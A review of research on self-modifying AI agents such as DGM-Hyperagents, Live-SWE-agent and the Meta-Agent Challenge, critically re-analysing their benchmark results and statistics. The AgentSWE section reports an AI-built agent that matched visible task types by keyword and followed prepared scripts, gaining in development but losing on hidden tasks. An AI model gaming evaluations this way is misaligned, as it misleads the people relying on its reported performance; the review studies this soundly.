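
A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and a meta-agent. The meta-agent can change any part of the program, including its own prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The full system, DGM-Hyperagents or DGM-H, keeps the DGM's archive and most of its outer loop but creates children differently:

```
DGM:      request ← diagnose(p)
          c ← p.modify(p, request)

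DGM-H:    c ← p.modify(p, archive)
```

Here `diagnose` is the DGM's fixed o1 step, which DGM-H does not have. In DGM-H, the parent's meta-agent has access to the archive and earlier test results, and it chooses what to change. If it writes a diagnosis routine for itself, its children inherit the routine and can rewrite it.

The starting program is very simple. On tasks other than coding, its task agent makes one model call and returns the reply. Its meta-agent has a command shell, a file editor that can replace single strings, and a one-sentence prompt telling it to modify any part of the codebase. The prompt does not describe the tasks, give the scores of earlier versions or mention where to find them.

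| Part | Meta Agent Search | DGM | DGM-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Task agent | Editable (one function) | Editable | Editable |
| Code that makes the edits | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Step that decides what to change | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parent | Fixed (the meta-agent always sees the whole archive) | Fixed lottery | Fixed lottery |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

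DGM-H uses the same lottery as the DGM, except that it compares each agent's score with the average of the three best scores in the archive instead of with 0.5. The lottery therefore still separates good agents from bad ones on tasks where nearly every score is far above or below 0.5.

### Coding, paper review and robot training

Zhang and colleagues tested DGM-H on Polyglot with the same models and the same 80 iterations as in the DGM experiment. Over five runs, its median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% (95% interval 23.1% to 28.0%). The DGM had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains are similar, although DGM-H had no diagnosis prompt written for coding. This test did not include a fixed meta-agent, so the earlier DGM experiment is still the main evidence on how fixed meta-agents compare with self-modifying agents in coding.

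The main experiment gave each system two other tasks in the same run of 100 iterations. In the first, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the second, the agent writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move by trial and error. During the search, the function has to teach the robot to walk forward. In the final test, the agent writes a new function to make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. A function that rewards only height teaches the robot to stand tall, which scores 0.348, but a robot that jumps can score more.

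Claude 4.5 Sonnet made all the edits and wrote the reward functions, and GPT-4o judged the papers. The table gives the median of five runs on test tasks that the search had not used, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review, accuracy | Robot reward, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 71.0% (59.0–75.0) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta-agent | 0% (0–13.0) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
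| DGM-H without an archive | 0% (0–56.0) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0% (0–51.0) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 59.0% (57.0–65.0) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing design by people | 63.0% | 0.348 |

The fixed meta-agent usually made no gain on paper review, but on the robot task it made about half of DGM-H's gain. The paper's summary that a fixed meta-agent leads to little or no improvement is therefore too strong for the robot task. The Decoder repeats the summary in its news report, *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*.

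The most informative comparison is with the customised DGM, for which Zhang and colleagues rewrote the diagnosis prompt to cover the new tasks, their results and the agent's logs. Its agents still edit their own code but can't change the prompt. DGM-H has the higher median on both tasks, though neither difference is statistically significant. On the robot task, the customised DGM often only made the robot stand tall, while DGM-H almost always found a way to make it jump. On paper review, the customised DGM's human-written prompt did nearly as well as the procedure DGM-H evolved. The practical advantage of DGM-H is that it doesn't need people to write that prompt.

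DGM-H's eight-point lead over the existing paper reviewer is less certain, because a score of 71% on 100 test papers has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The conference decisions are also public, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training, and Zhang and colleagues did not control for this.

### What the meta-agents added to themselves

Many of the meta-agents' changes to their own code gave them more information. One meta-agent wrote a function that reads past test results, calculates a success rate and adds it to the prompt for the next edit. Other changes added a record of every version's score and a file of notes that later versions can read.

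The notes from one run show how this works. Version 55 accepted only 25% of the papers and predicted 63% of the decisions correctly. Version 64 accepted 53% and predicted 61% correctly, but version 66 accepted 94% and predicted only 52% correctly. The meta-agent blamed this on phrases in the reviewer's prompt such as "critical yet fair", and replaced them with explicit grounds for rejection. In an earlier note, it had concluded more generally that a model needs "structured processes, not attitude instructions". On the robot task, many reward functions crashed because they used variables that don't exist in the simulator, so the meta-agent compiled a list of the ones that do.

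These additions are uneven in quality. In the notes, 63% counts as better than 61%, though the difference is only two papers in a hundred. As printed in the paper, the function that summarises recent results takes the last ten files without sorting them by date, so they may not be recent. Another addition prompts the meta-agent to be bold while many iterations remain and cautious near the end. Any number above five counts as "many", so in a run of 100 iterations the advice stays the same until the last few.

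Zhang and colleagues note that nobody asked for this machinery. From reading the code, they credit it with the system's later success, but they did not remove the additions one at a time to see which ones mattered.

### Learning to give a valid answer

The starting agent scores 0% on paper review because its replies are not in the format the scoring program expects. One reviewer that accepted 99% of the papers scored 49%, so about half the papers in the sample were acceptances, and an agent that always gave the same valid answer would score about 50%. About 50 points of DGM-H's rise from 0% to 71% therefore require no judgement about papers. The best run of the original DGM scored 51%, no better than a constant answer.

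The fixed meta-agent's result also means less than it seems to. Its best run scored 13%, so in 100 iterations it never got the format working reliably. A programmer who saw the failed outputs would have fixed this first, but the fixed meta-agent worked from a prompt that didn't mention outputs or scores, which it couldn't change. A self-modifying meta-agent could change its prompt, and once one version had started to read the results, all its descendants could do the same.

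The scoring rules made the format even more important. An agent that got none of the first ten papers right received no further tests on either task, and the loop counted the missing tests as zeros. An agent that wrote much better reward functions therefore got at most half the credit for them until it could also format a review. This rule applied to every system, but it most harmed those that were slow to fix the format.

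As in the DGM experiment, the fixed meta-agent was deliberately simple. Zhang and colleagues describe it as their version of Meta Agent Search, but its prompt lacked the task description and earlier scores that Hu and colleagues gave their meta-agent. The experiment shows that a self-modifying agent can make up for a nearly empty prompt.

### Five runs and the significance test

Zhang and colleagues report that DGM-H beats the fixed meta-agent on both tasks with p < 0.05, and they name the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test pairs the runs of two methods, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. Five differences can have 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, all equally likely if the methods are equally good. The most extreme result, with every difference in favour of the same method, gives

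$$p_{\text{one-sided}} = \frac{1}{32} \approx 0.031 \qquad\qquad p_{\text{two-sided}} = \frac{2}{32} = 0.0625$$

A two-sided test on five pairs can never reach p < 0.05. The researchers either used a one-sided test, which assumes in advance which method could be better, or paired something other than the five runs, but the paper doesn't specify which.

The runs of the two methods have no natural pairing, so a test that compares all ten results is more suitable, and it leads to the same conclusion. The ends of the paper's intervals are again the worst and best of the five runs, so DGM-H's worst run on paper review scored 59%, while the fixed meta-agent's best scored 13%. On the robot task, the corresponding scores were 0.355 and 0.348, so the two sets of results were close but did not overlap. Ten results can be divided between the two methods, five each, in 252 ways. Only two of those separate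 the methods completely, so the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The same holds for every comparison that the paper calls significant. The difference between these two systems is real, but how weak the fixed one was remains in doubt.

### Measuring how well a meta-agent improves others

To measure directly how good a meta-agent is at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues introduce improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze a meta-agent M and let it produce up to k new task agents from a starting agent A and its descendants. The measure is then

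$$\text{imp@}k = S(A^{*}) - S(A)$$

where S is the score on test tasks and A\* is the new agent with the best score on a separate validation set. Because M stays frozen, it gets no chance to improve during the measurement. The measure also depends on the task and on how bad A is. Zhang and colleagues note that it treats a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 as equal to one from 0.0 to 0.1, although the first is usually harder.

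The test task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The grader receives the problem, a candidate solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines, then assigns one of four marks. Its accuracy is the share of its marks that match those of human experts. None of the meta-agents had worked on this task before.

Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards. They chose it by how much its descendants improved on it, with D for the set of its descendants and α for an agent's score:

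$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j\in D(i)} (\alpha_j-\alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,\text{dist}(i,j)}$$

Here dist(i, j) is the number of generations between the two agents, so gains in later generations count for less. Suppose an agent scores 0.40, its two children score 0.60 and 0.50, and a grandchild scores 0.65. The gains over the first agent are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.25, which become 0.12, 0.06 and 0.09 after discounting, for an average of 0.09. Like the clade estimate in the HGM, this rule rates an agent by its descendants' scores. Its weakness is that an agent can rate well by introducing a fault that its children merely repair. The rule uses only scores from the old tasks, so it could not favour hyperagents that happened to suit mathematics.

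Each run then lasted 50 iterations. In separate conditions, the researchers carried over the whole hyperagent, only its meta-agent, only its task agent, or neither. They reset the meta-agent before every edit, so it could not change. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

| Carried over from the earlier run | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
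| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Meta-agent only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both parts | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

The meta-agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. It worked just as well with the original task agent as with the one it had evolved alongside. Agents from the customised DGM runs had a median gain of zero in the same kind of test, which suggests that their earlier success came from the prompts people had written for each task.

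Here too, every starting grader scored zero or nearly zero, because of its output format or because it was built for other tasks. But fixing the format can't explain the whole gain. One evolved grader's prompt includes an estimate that about 35% of solutions deserve full marks and 35% deserve none. Always giving full marks, or always giving none, would therefore be right about a third of the time, and all ten runs that carried over an evolved meta-agent did far better. They also came close to ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader designed by people, which scores 67% on the same test solutions.

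It is unknown how well these meta-agents would transfer to more distant work, such as repairing a large codebase. Grading a proof is similar to reviewing a paper, since both require the agent to read a technical text and choose a label. A hyperagent wrote a tool for paper review that warns when one label dominates the answers, and the same tool is useful for grading proofs. The test also equalized the number of iterations but not spending. An evolved meta-agent may make many more model calls per edit than the original one, up to a time limit, and part of its advantage may come from those extra calls.

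### Improve first, then freeze

In the transfer test, both the meta-agent that gained nothing and the one that gained 62 points were fixed. They used the same model and differed only in their code and prompts. A fixed meta-agent can therefore work well if a person or an automated process has improved it first.

Freezing the hyperagents also seems to have reduced their performance very little. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the transferred hyperagents keep editing themselves for 200 iterations on the mathematics task. Their median score was 64.0% (interval 55.0% to 72.0%), compared with 63.0% for the frozen versions after 50 iterations. There may have been little left to gain, because the human-designed grader scores only a few points higher. On this task, at least, self-modification helped mainly while the meta-agent was still poor.

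Lee and colleagues recommended a similar manual process, using several short trial runs to refine the instructions of their fixed designer. DGM-H automates that preparation. A run of 100 iterations on paper review and robot rewards uses about 84 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), of which 33 million go to the edits and the rest to testing. If the resulting meta-agent works on many later tasks, its owner needs to do this run only once. The owner can also inspect the frozen code before using it, as with any fixed meta-agent.

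Zhang and colleagues tested a frozen evolved meta-agent and a frozen, nearly empty one, but not a frozen meta-agent with a good prompt written by people. A few sentences telling the original meta-agent to read the results, keep notes and check for lopsided answers might have produced much of the gain. If so, people could easily have supplied the useful methods that the evolved meta-agents discovered.

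### Gains that carry over but do not speed up

If improvements to the meta-agent build on one another, a system that starts with an evolved hyperagent should stay ahead of one that starts from scratch. After 200 iterations on mathematics grading, DGM-H from scratch had a median of 61.0%, with an interval from 51.0% to 68.0%. The runs that started with transferred hyperagents improved faster but finished only three points higher, which is not a significant difference.

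In a further run, Zhang and colleagues started from an evolved meta-agent, with ProofAutoGrader as the initial task agent. Accuracy on the 100 test solutions rose from 67% to 70%. On the full benchmark, it rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, but that set includes the 200 solutions used for training and validation in the search. ProofAutoGrader tended to give full marks or zero to solutions that merited intermediate marks, and the new grader gives intermediate marks more often. The average error barely changed, from 0.178 to 0.175.

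Part of this gain may come from fitting the prompt to the benchmark. The evolved prompt includes how often each mark should occur, for instance that "almost correct" applies to about 6% of solutions. These frequencies help on this collection, but they would mislead a teacher whose students make different mistakes.

The Decoder wrote that the approach could make self-accelerating AI possible, meaning that later improvements would come faster than earlier ones because the improver had become better. Zhang and colleagues present this only as a possibility. In their experiments, progress levels off within a few hundred iterations, and they suspect the fixed tasks and scoring are the cause.

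### Letting agents choose the parents

DGM-H's main experiments use the fixed lottery to choose parents. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues made that rule editable too. The system began by choosing parents at random, and at each iteration the newest agent in the archive applied its own version of the rule. The table shows the average over paper review and robot rewards, again as medians of five runs.

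| How the loop chose parents | Test score |
|---|---|
| At random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| By a rule that agents could edit | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| By the hand-designed lottery | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of these differences is significant. In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of a standard method called Upper Confidence Bound, which adds a bonus to the scores of agents with few children:

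$$\text{bonus} = w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}$$

Here n is the number of children an agent has, N is the total for all agents and w sets how much the bonus counts. The method is in any textbook on the subject, so the model probably recalled it. Later versions added bonuses for variety and recency, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this complexity made the rules fragile. Making the selection rule editable also adds a new risk, because a bad edit to it affects the next choice for the whole archive, whereas a bad edit in the ordinary DGM-H affects one branch of the tree.

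*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up system with a related weakness. One agent rewrites the code of optimisers, programs in which a neural network steers a search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. A second agent, the hyper agent, edits the first agent's prompt file and its own instructions. The system keeps a tree of optimisers and picks parents much as the DGM does. According to its pseudocode, however, it keeps only the current version of each agent and overwrites it at each step. After a bad edit, the system can therefore return to an earlier optimiser but not to an earlier hyper agent.

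Yu and colleagues report that their system's optimisers beat the best human-designed ones on three classes of problems. These results support automated design, but a comparison with human designs can't show how much the hyper agent gained from editing itself.

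## Results on software tasks with recent models

The DGM's software experiments used a model from 2024 and a deliberately crude starting editor. Since then, coding agents have become good enough that a researcher can give one a description and ask for a finished agent. Studies from late 2025 and 2026 measure how well this works, and in others, recent models extend or rewrite their own scaffolds.

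### What coding agents build in a day

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, a coding agent such as Claude Code acts as a fixed meta-agent. It gets a sandbox, written instructions and a scoring service, and must write a complete agent before time runs out. The limit is 12 hours for mathematics, science questions and competitive programming, and 24 hours for software repairs and command-line tasks. (An appendix gives 12 hours for the best repair agent.)

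For the repairs, the researchers divided SWE-bench Verified into two halves of 250 tasks, with little overlap in repositories. The designer can test its agent on the first half and see which tasks the agent solved. The second half determines the final score and is kept in a separate container that the designer can't access. Every finished agent runs on the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so differences in score come mainly from the scaffolds. Each designer had three runs, and the researchers also tested two human-written scaffolds, Terminus-2 and OpenHands, three times each.

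| Designer | SWE-bench, three runs (%) | Mean (%) | Terminal-Bench, mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Terminus-2) | 61.6, 62.4, 67.2 | 63.7 | 32.6 |
| People (OpenHands) | 55.2, 54.4, 53.6 | 54.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.0, 65.2, 53.6 | 60.9 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.8, 44.4, 45.6 | 47.6 | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.0, 51.2, 21.6 | 44.3 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4, 24.8, 46.8 | 39.3 | 23.2 |
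| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0, 22.0, 48.0 | 37.3 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.0, 12.4, 44.4 | 32.3 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6.0, 41.2, 40.8 | 29.3 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.8, 50.0, 6.8 | 24.5 | 18.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

The best agent, designed by Opus 4.7, solved 65.2% of the repairs. On average, Opus 4.7's agents solved slightly fewer than Terminus-2 but clearly more than OpenHands, so whether it matches human designers depends on which human-designed agent it is compared with. On the command-line tasks, Opus 4.7 beat both. Across all five domains, only 5 of the 39 combinations of designer and domain exceeded the stronger human baseline, and the designer was a Claude model in four of them.

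Most designers were unreliable. Opus 4.6 produced one agent that solved 60.0% of the repairs and another that solved 21.6%. In a third of the combinations, the standard deviation over three runs was above 10 points, while the largest for a human-designed baseline was 5.3. This comparison somewhat favors the human-designed baselines, because the three runs of Terminus-2 test the same finished agent, while each run of a designer produces a new one. A user can address this by generating several agents and keeping the one that does best on the development tasks.

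The 65.2% agent is a simple loop with a few additions. Before the first model call, it extracts class and function names from the issue and searches the repository for them, so the model starts with the relevant code in its context. Its tools search, read files with line numbers and make small edits, and the editing tool blocks changes to test files. When the model signals that it has finished, the scaffold checks the patch and makes the model continue if the patch is empty or contains a syntax error.

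Several of these ideas had appeared in earlier work. The DGM found a check for empty patches and patches that change only tests, and Meta-Harness found that gathering information before the first model call helps. A capable fixed designer can therefore find in one session some of the features that took the DGM many generations. None of the best agents in the challenge used elaborate planning or teams of sub-agents.

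Designers that did well tended to work longer in total and to leave more time between tests. This is a correlation, and stronger models may simply work longer. The number of tests designers ran had little relation to their final score. The failures are easier to interpret. Designers rarely checked how much time they had left, and some of their agents saved no partial answers, so those agents scored zero when they timed out.

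### Building an agent to order

A designer in the challenge knows which benchmark its agent will face, but someone who commissions an agent for their own work can usually offer only a description and a few examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the second situation with 25 tasks. In ten, the designer builds an agent from scratch, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In another ten, it adds a feature to an existing product such as Aider or OpenHands. In the last five, it improves a working agent's score on a benchmark.

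For the first two kinds of task, the designer sees the written requirements and two example cases. An AI judge then grades the finished agent on six hidden cases, which also cover requirements that the examples leave out. An agent that crashes, runs out of time or returns nothing usable scores zero. In the main comparison, each of five models ran once per task inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

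For the improvement tasks, Wang and colleagues report the share of the possible gain that the designer achieved. With J₀ for the starting agent's score and J for the new agent's, both out of 100, this is

$$S = 100\times\frac{J-J_0}{100-J_0}$$

An agent whose score rises from 40 to 46 has closed 10% of the gap to 100. A negative value means the new agent is worse than the old one.

| Designer | New agents (0–100) | Added features (0–100) | Improvement: gap closed (%) |
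|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The scores for new agents are low partly because the tasks are hard. The researchers took each task from a mature open-source system and added requirements. Still, 20 of the 50 new agents scored zero, and only three scored above 50.

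The improvement tasks most closely resemble the searches that Meta-Harness and the DGM carry out. The chosen agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the examples available during development, but only 1.8 on hidden examples from the same pool. For PinchBench, a set of everyday assistant tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an agent that recognised the visible types of task by keyword and followed a prepared script for each. This agent gained 59.4 points in development but lost 15.1 on the hidden tasks. When a search reports scores on the same tasks it used for searching, as Meta-Harness did on TerminalBench-2, those scores could include gains that do not carry over to new tasks.

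Reading an agent's code is a limited safeguard. Wang and colleagues had an AI judge review the source code of every newly built agent. Agents that scored zero in use averaged 44.2 for their code, and the rest averaged 45.8. These averages exclude Qwen's agents, which did poorly on both measures. Much of the code looked complete but failed when it ran. A person who knows what to look for can still spot a hard-coded answer, but only running the agent on new cases shows whether it works.

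Scores again varied widely between repeated builds. In three attempts to add the same feature to a tutoring program, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Providing more examples did not reliably raise scores. Increasing the number of examples from zero to two raised the scores on two tasks by about 30 points each, but increasing it from two to four left one score unchanged and lowered the other from 33.5 to 15.2. That drop is hard to interpret because there were only three builds per condition.

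Both benchmarks test only designers that build or improve a separate agent. The format of *AIE-Bench* (Mishra, Palanimalai and colleagues, 2026) also allows self-modification. A meta-agent proposes changes to a target agent, which can be a different agent or the meta-agent itself. The tasks involve command-line work or require calling tools. A benchmark of this kind could compare designing another agent with self-modification if both had the same tasks and limits.

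### Tools that last for one task

SICA and the DGM modify an agent over many rounds and then use the result on every task. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has the agent modify itself while it works on a task. The agent starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command shell. It learns from its prompt that it may write its own tools as scripts. After every step, it receives a short message prompting it to consider whether a new or better tool would help.

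This is a narrow form of self-modification. The agent can change its tools, but its prompt and control loop stay the same. It has no archive, parents or scoring. Its tools are lost when the task ends, so an improvement made on one issue cannot help with the next.

Many of the tools resemble those that earlier systems took several generations to develop. One replaces text in a file and prints a warning if the old text isn't there. The standard shell command for this, `sed`, reports success even when it has changed nothing, which can mislead the model. Other tools are specific to one issue. For example, while working on library software, the agent wrote a script that displays catalogue records in MARC, a binary format that it couldn't otherwise read easily.

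| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per issue, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04, $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28, $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56, $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46, $0.48 |

These scores cover all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gains of 16 to 24 tasks are modest, but they appear with all four models and cost very little. With Claude, the tools add 12 cents per issue, so the extra cost would reach that of a $22,000 DGM run after about 180,000 issues. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 tasks in four languages, the agent solved 45.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The larger hand-written scaffold SWE-agent solved 43.6% with the same model, a difference that could be due to chance.

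Xia and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 50 tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The agent solved 62% without new tools and 64% when only the first prompt mentioned them. Adding a reminder after every step raised this to 76%. The reminder seems to matter most, although its 12-point gain amounts to just six tasks. The method's total gain of 14 points on this sample is also an overestimate, since the gain on the full benchmark was 4.8 points.

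This freedom can make a weak model perform worse. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% because it often misunderstood the purpose of writing tools and got stuck in a loop. GPT-3.5's performance also fell in STOP.

### The comparison on 60 tasks

Xia and colleagues also compared their agent with three earlier self-modifying systems on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. Their agent solved 65.0% of the tasks without a search. SICA, the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved between 50.0% and 56.7% after long searches.

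The new agent solved five more of the 60 tasks than the best earlier system, a lead of about one standard error if the two sets of results are independent. The earlier systems' scores come from the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper. The systems also started from different scaffolds. The three earlier systems began with an agent that solved 40.0% of the subset with GPT-5 mini. The new agent began with mini-SWE-agent, which solves 59.8% of the full benchmark with the same model before writing any tools. Much of the 25-point difference between 40% and 65% may therefore come from the better starting point.

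On the full benchmark, unmodified mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini solves only eight fewer tasks than the Huxley-Gödel Machine did in its largest run, which reached 61.4%. A search that starts from a weak scaffold can use most of its budget just to match a simple one that people have already written.

### A fixed strategy against an editable one

One test of Hierarchical Self-Improvement, the system in which the model chooses its own parent versions, is relevant to fixed meta-agents. Zhou ran the test on text-based games, so it is only indirect evidence about software. In this system, a scaffold plays the game, a strategy program determines how to improve the scaffold, and a third program can rewrite the strategy. The third program never changes, so it acts as a fixed meta-agent that improves the first meta-agent, the strategy program.

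The system uses the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, at all three levels. Zhou compared the full system with a version whose strategy stays fixed. The scores are percentages of progress through each game.

| Game | Starting scaffold | Fixed strategy | Editable strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
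| NetHack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 18.9 | 33.1 | 41.4 |

The fixed strategy achieved about three-fifths of the average gain, roughly the same share as the fixed editor in the DGM experiment. The editable strategy did better in every game, most of all in TextWorld. In Crafter, the third program wrote lessons from successful edits into the strategy, such as giving the model a structured summary of the game instead of raw observations.

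These scores come from the kinds of task used in the search, with new random starting positions. On a sixth game, BabaIsAI, Zhou held out some tasks for testing, and the advantage nearly disappeared. The fixed strategy scored 100%, 96% and 34% on three groups of unseen tasks, and the editable one scored 98%, 100% and 36%. The first two groups were almost too easy to show a difference, but the third was hard enough to show one. Each search lasted only five iterations and followed a single line of versions, so another run might give a different gap.

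### Whether scaffold gains survive a change of model

Foundation models improve quickly, so a scaffold has little lasting value if its benefit disappears with the next model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over by running the DGM's finished agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the search.

The agent from the software-repair run raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19.0% with the starting scaffold to 59.5%. The agent from the programming-exercise run raised the model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

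The difference probably comes from what the improvements fixed. With the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better on repairs than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the scaffold was limiting both models. Its editor overwrote whole files, which is a serious problem for any model working in a large repository, and the new agent fixed this. Most Polyglot exercises require only one short file, where precise editing matters less. The Polyglot search also selected changes that helped o3-mini, and those changes had done little for Claude 3.5 Sonnet either.

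An improvement to the scaffold can carry over to the next model and still become unnecessary for later ones. In SelfSearch, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 models solved 75.0% and 81.7% of the tasks with much the same starting scaffold that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used to solve 19.0%, so the newer models can work around an obstacle that held the older one back. The best scaffold from the DGM's run raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 40 points, but a model that already solves about 80% of the tasks can gain at most about 20.

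Other results suggest that strong models depend less on elaborate scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent solved 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro, using only a shell. *RSIHub* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 in a later version of the same minimal scaffold and in Codex, a full commercial product. Over six runs on TerminalBench-2, the minimal scaffold averaged 59.6% and Codex 64.0%. On customer-service tasks for a bank, they averaged 24.6% and 29.6%. The more elaborate scaffold still helped, but only by four to five points.

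Zhou cites a more sceptical study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution* (2026), which reports that agents with automatically improved scaffolds may do no better than the original agent given more attempts. The comparison matters because many discovered features, such as the DGM's three attempts per task, are also ways of using more compute on each answer.

### Why scores from different papers cannot rank the two approaches

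The highest scores on SWE-bench Verified might seem to settle which approach is better. The table shows a selection.

| System | Who makes the edits | Model doing the repairs | Search budget | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | The agent itself | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | About $22,000 | 200 | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent itself | GPT-5 mini | 8,000 tests | 500 | 61.4% |
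| *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, best run | A fixed designer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 hours | 250 | 65.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent | The agent itself, during each task | Gemini 3 Pro | None | 500 | 77.4% |
| SelfSearch, control | A fixed starting agent | DeepSeek V4 | Ten generations | 120 | 83.8% |
| SelfSearch | The agent itself | DeepSeek V4 | Ten generations | 120 | 86.7% |

The two highest scores come from the same study, one with each approach, and their starting scaffold already scored 81.7%. Most of the difference between the top and bottom of the table therefore comes from the models. The DGM's starting scaffold scored about 20% with the Claude models of its time, so changing the model can add about 60 points. Choosing between a fixed editor and a self-modifying one made a difference of 11 points in the DGM's controlled experiment and about three in SelfSearch with DeepSeek.

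The choice of tasks also changes scores by more than most of the disputed gaps. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent solved 70.6% of the full benchmark but 62% of the 50 tasks in Xia and colleagues' random sample. *HarnessX* (2026), which uses a separate designer running on Claude Opus 4.6, has a different sample of 55 SWE-bench tasks. On a sample that small, a score near 70% has a standard error of about six percentage points.

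The papers measure budgets in different units. The table lists dollars, tests, hours and generations, and *HarnessX* limits its designer to between 100 and 175 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Papers also differ in which result they report. Opus 4.7's best agent in *The Meta-Agent Challenge* scored 65.2%, but the model's average over three runs was 60.9%. The score from a paper with only one run could fall anywhere in that range.

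Finally, the tasks have been public for years, so newer models have had more opportunity to train on the solutions. That would raise their scores with any scaffold and leave less room for a better scaffold to improve them. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* lists this among its limitations.

### Four methods in one framework

The RSIHub framework removes several of these differences by running different methods of improving agents on the same infrastructure, with the scoring out of their reach. Wang and colleagues used it to compare four methods, with GPT-5.4 for all the agents and Codex making the edits. Each run allowed at most ten generations, with one new agent in each.

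The method based on *Hyperagents* can edit parts of its own improvement procedure as well as the agent. The other three methods, AHE, A-Evolve and GEPA, keep this procedure fixed. All four are adaptations, so they may perform differently from the originals.

Each method started once from the minimal scaffold and once from Codex, on both TerminalBench-2 and the banking tasks. Wang and colleagues kept some tasks out of the search entirely. They report the results on these tasks as shares of the whole benchmark, which convert to the following numbers of solved tasks:

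| Held-out tasks | Unmodified agent | AHE | A-Evolve | GEPA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, minimal scaffold (20) | 10 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Terminal, Codex (20) | 13 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Banking, minimal scaffold (27) | 9 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Banking, Codex (27) | 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Total (94) | 35 | 42 | 43 | 41 | 43 |

The method with an editable procedure ties with A-Evolve, and all four methods score within two tasks of each other. No method leads in every setting. However, with only ten generations, an improved procedure has little time to improve the results.

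Even the gains over the unmodified agents are uncertain. On all 97 banking tasks, Codex solved 24.7% before any changes, and AHE raised this to 34.0%, the largest gain on that benchmark. But when Wang and colleagues ran the unmodified Codex agent three more times in the same framework, it averaged 33.0%. The original 24.7% therefore seems unusually low, and nearly all of the apparent improvement may be noise. The gain over the minimal scaffold on TerminalBench-2 is more convincing, because two methods reached 69.7% while the unmodified agent averaged between 57% and 60% in repeated runs.

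### A test that would settle the ranking

A decisive experiment would keep the DGM's basic comparison between a fixed editor and a self-modifying one. Both would use the same model, starting scaffold, step for proposing changes and rule for choosing parents. Both would also have the same amount of money to spend, which the DGM's comparison did not ensure.

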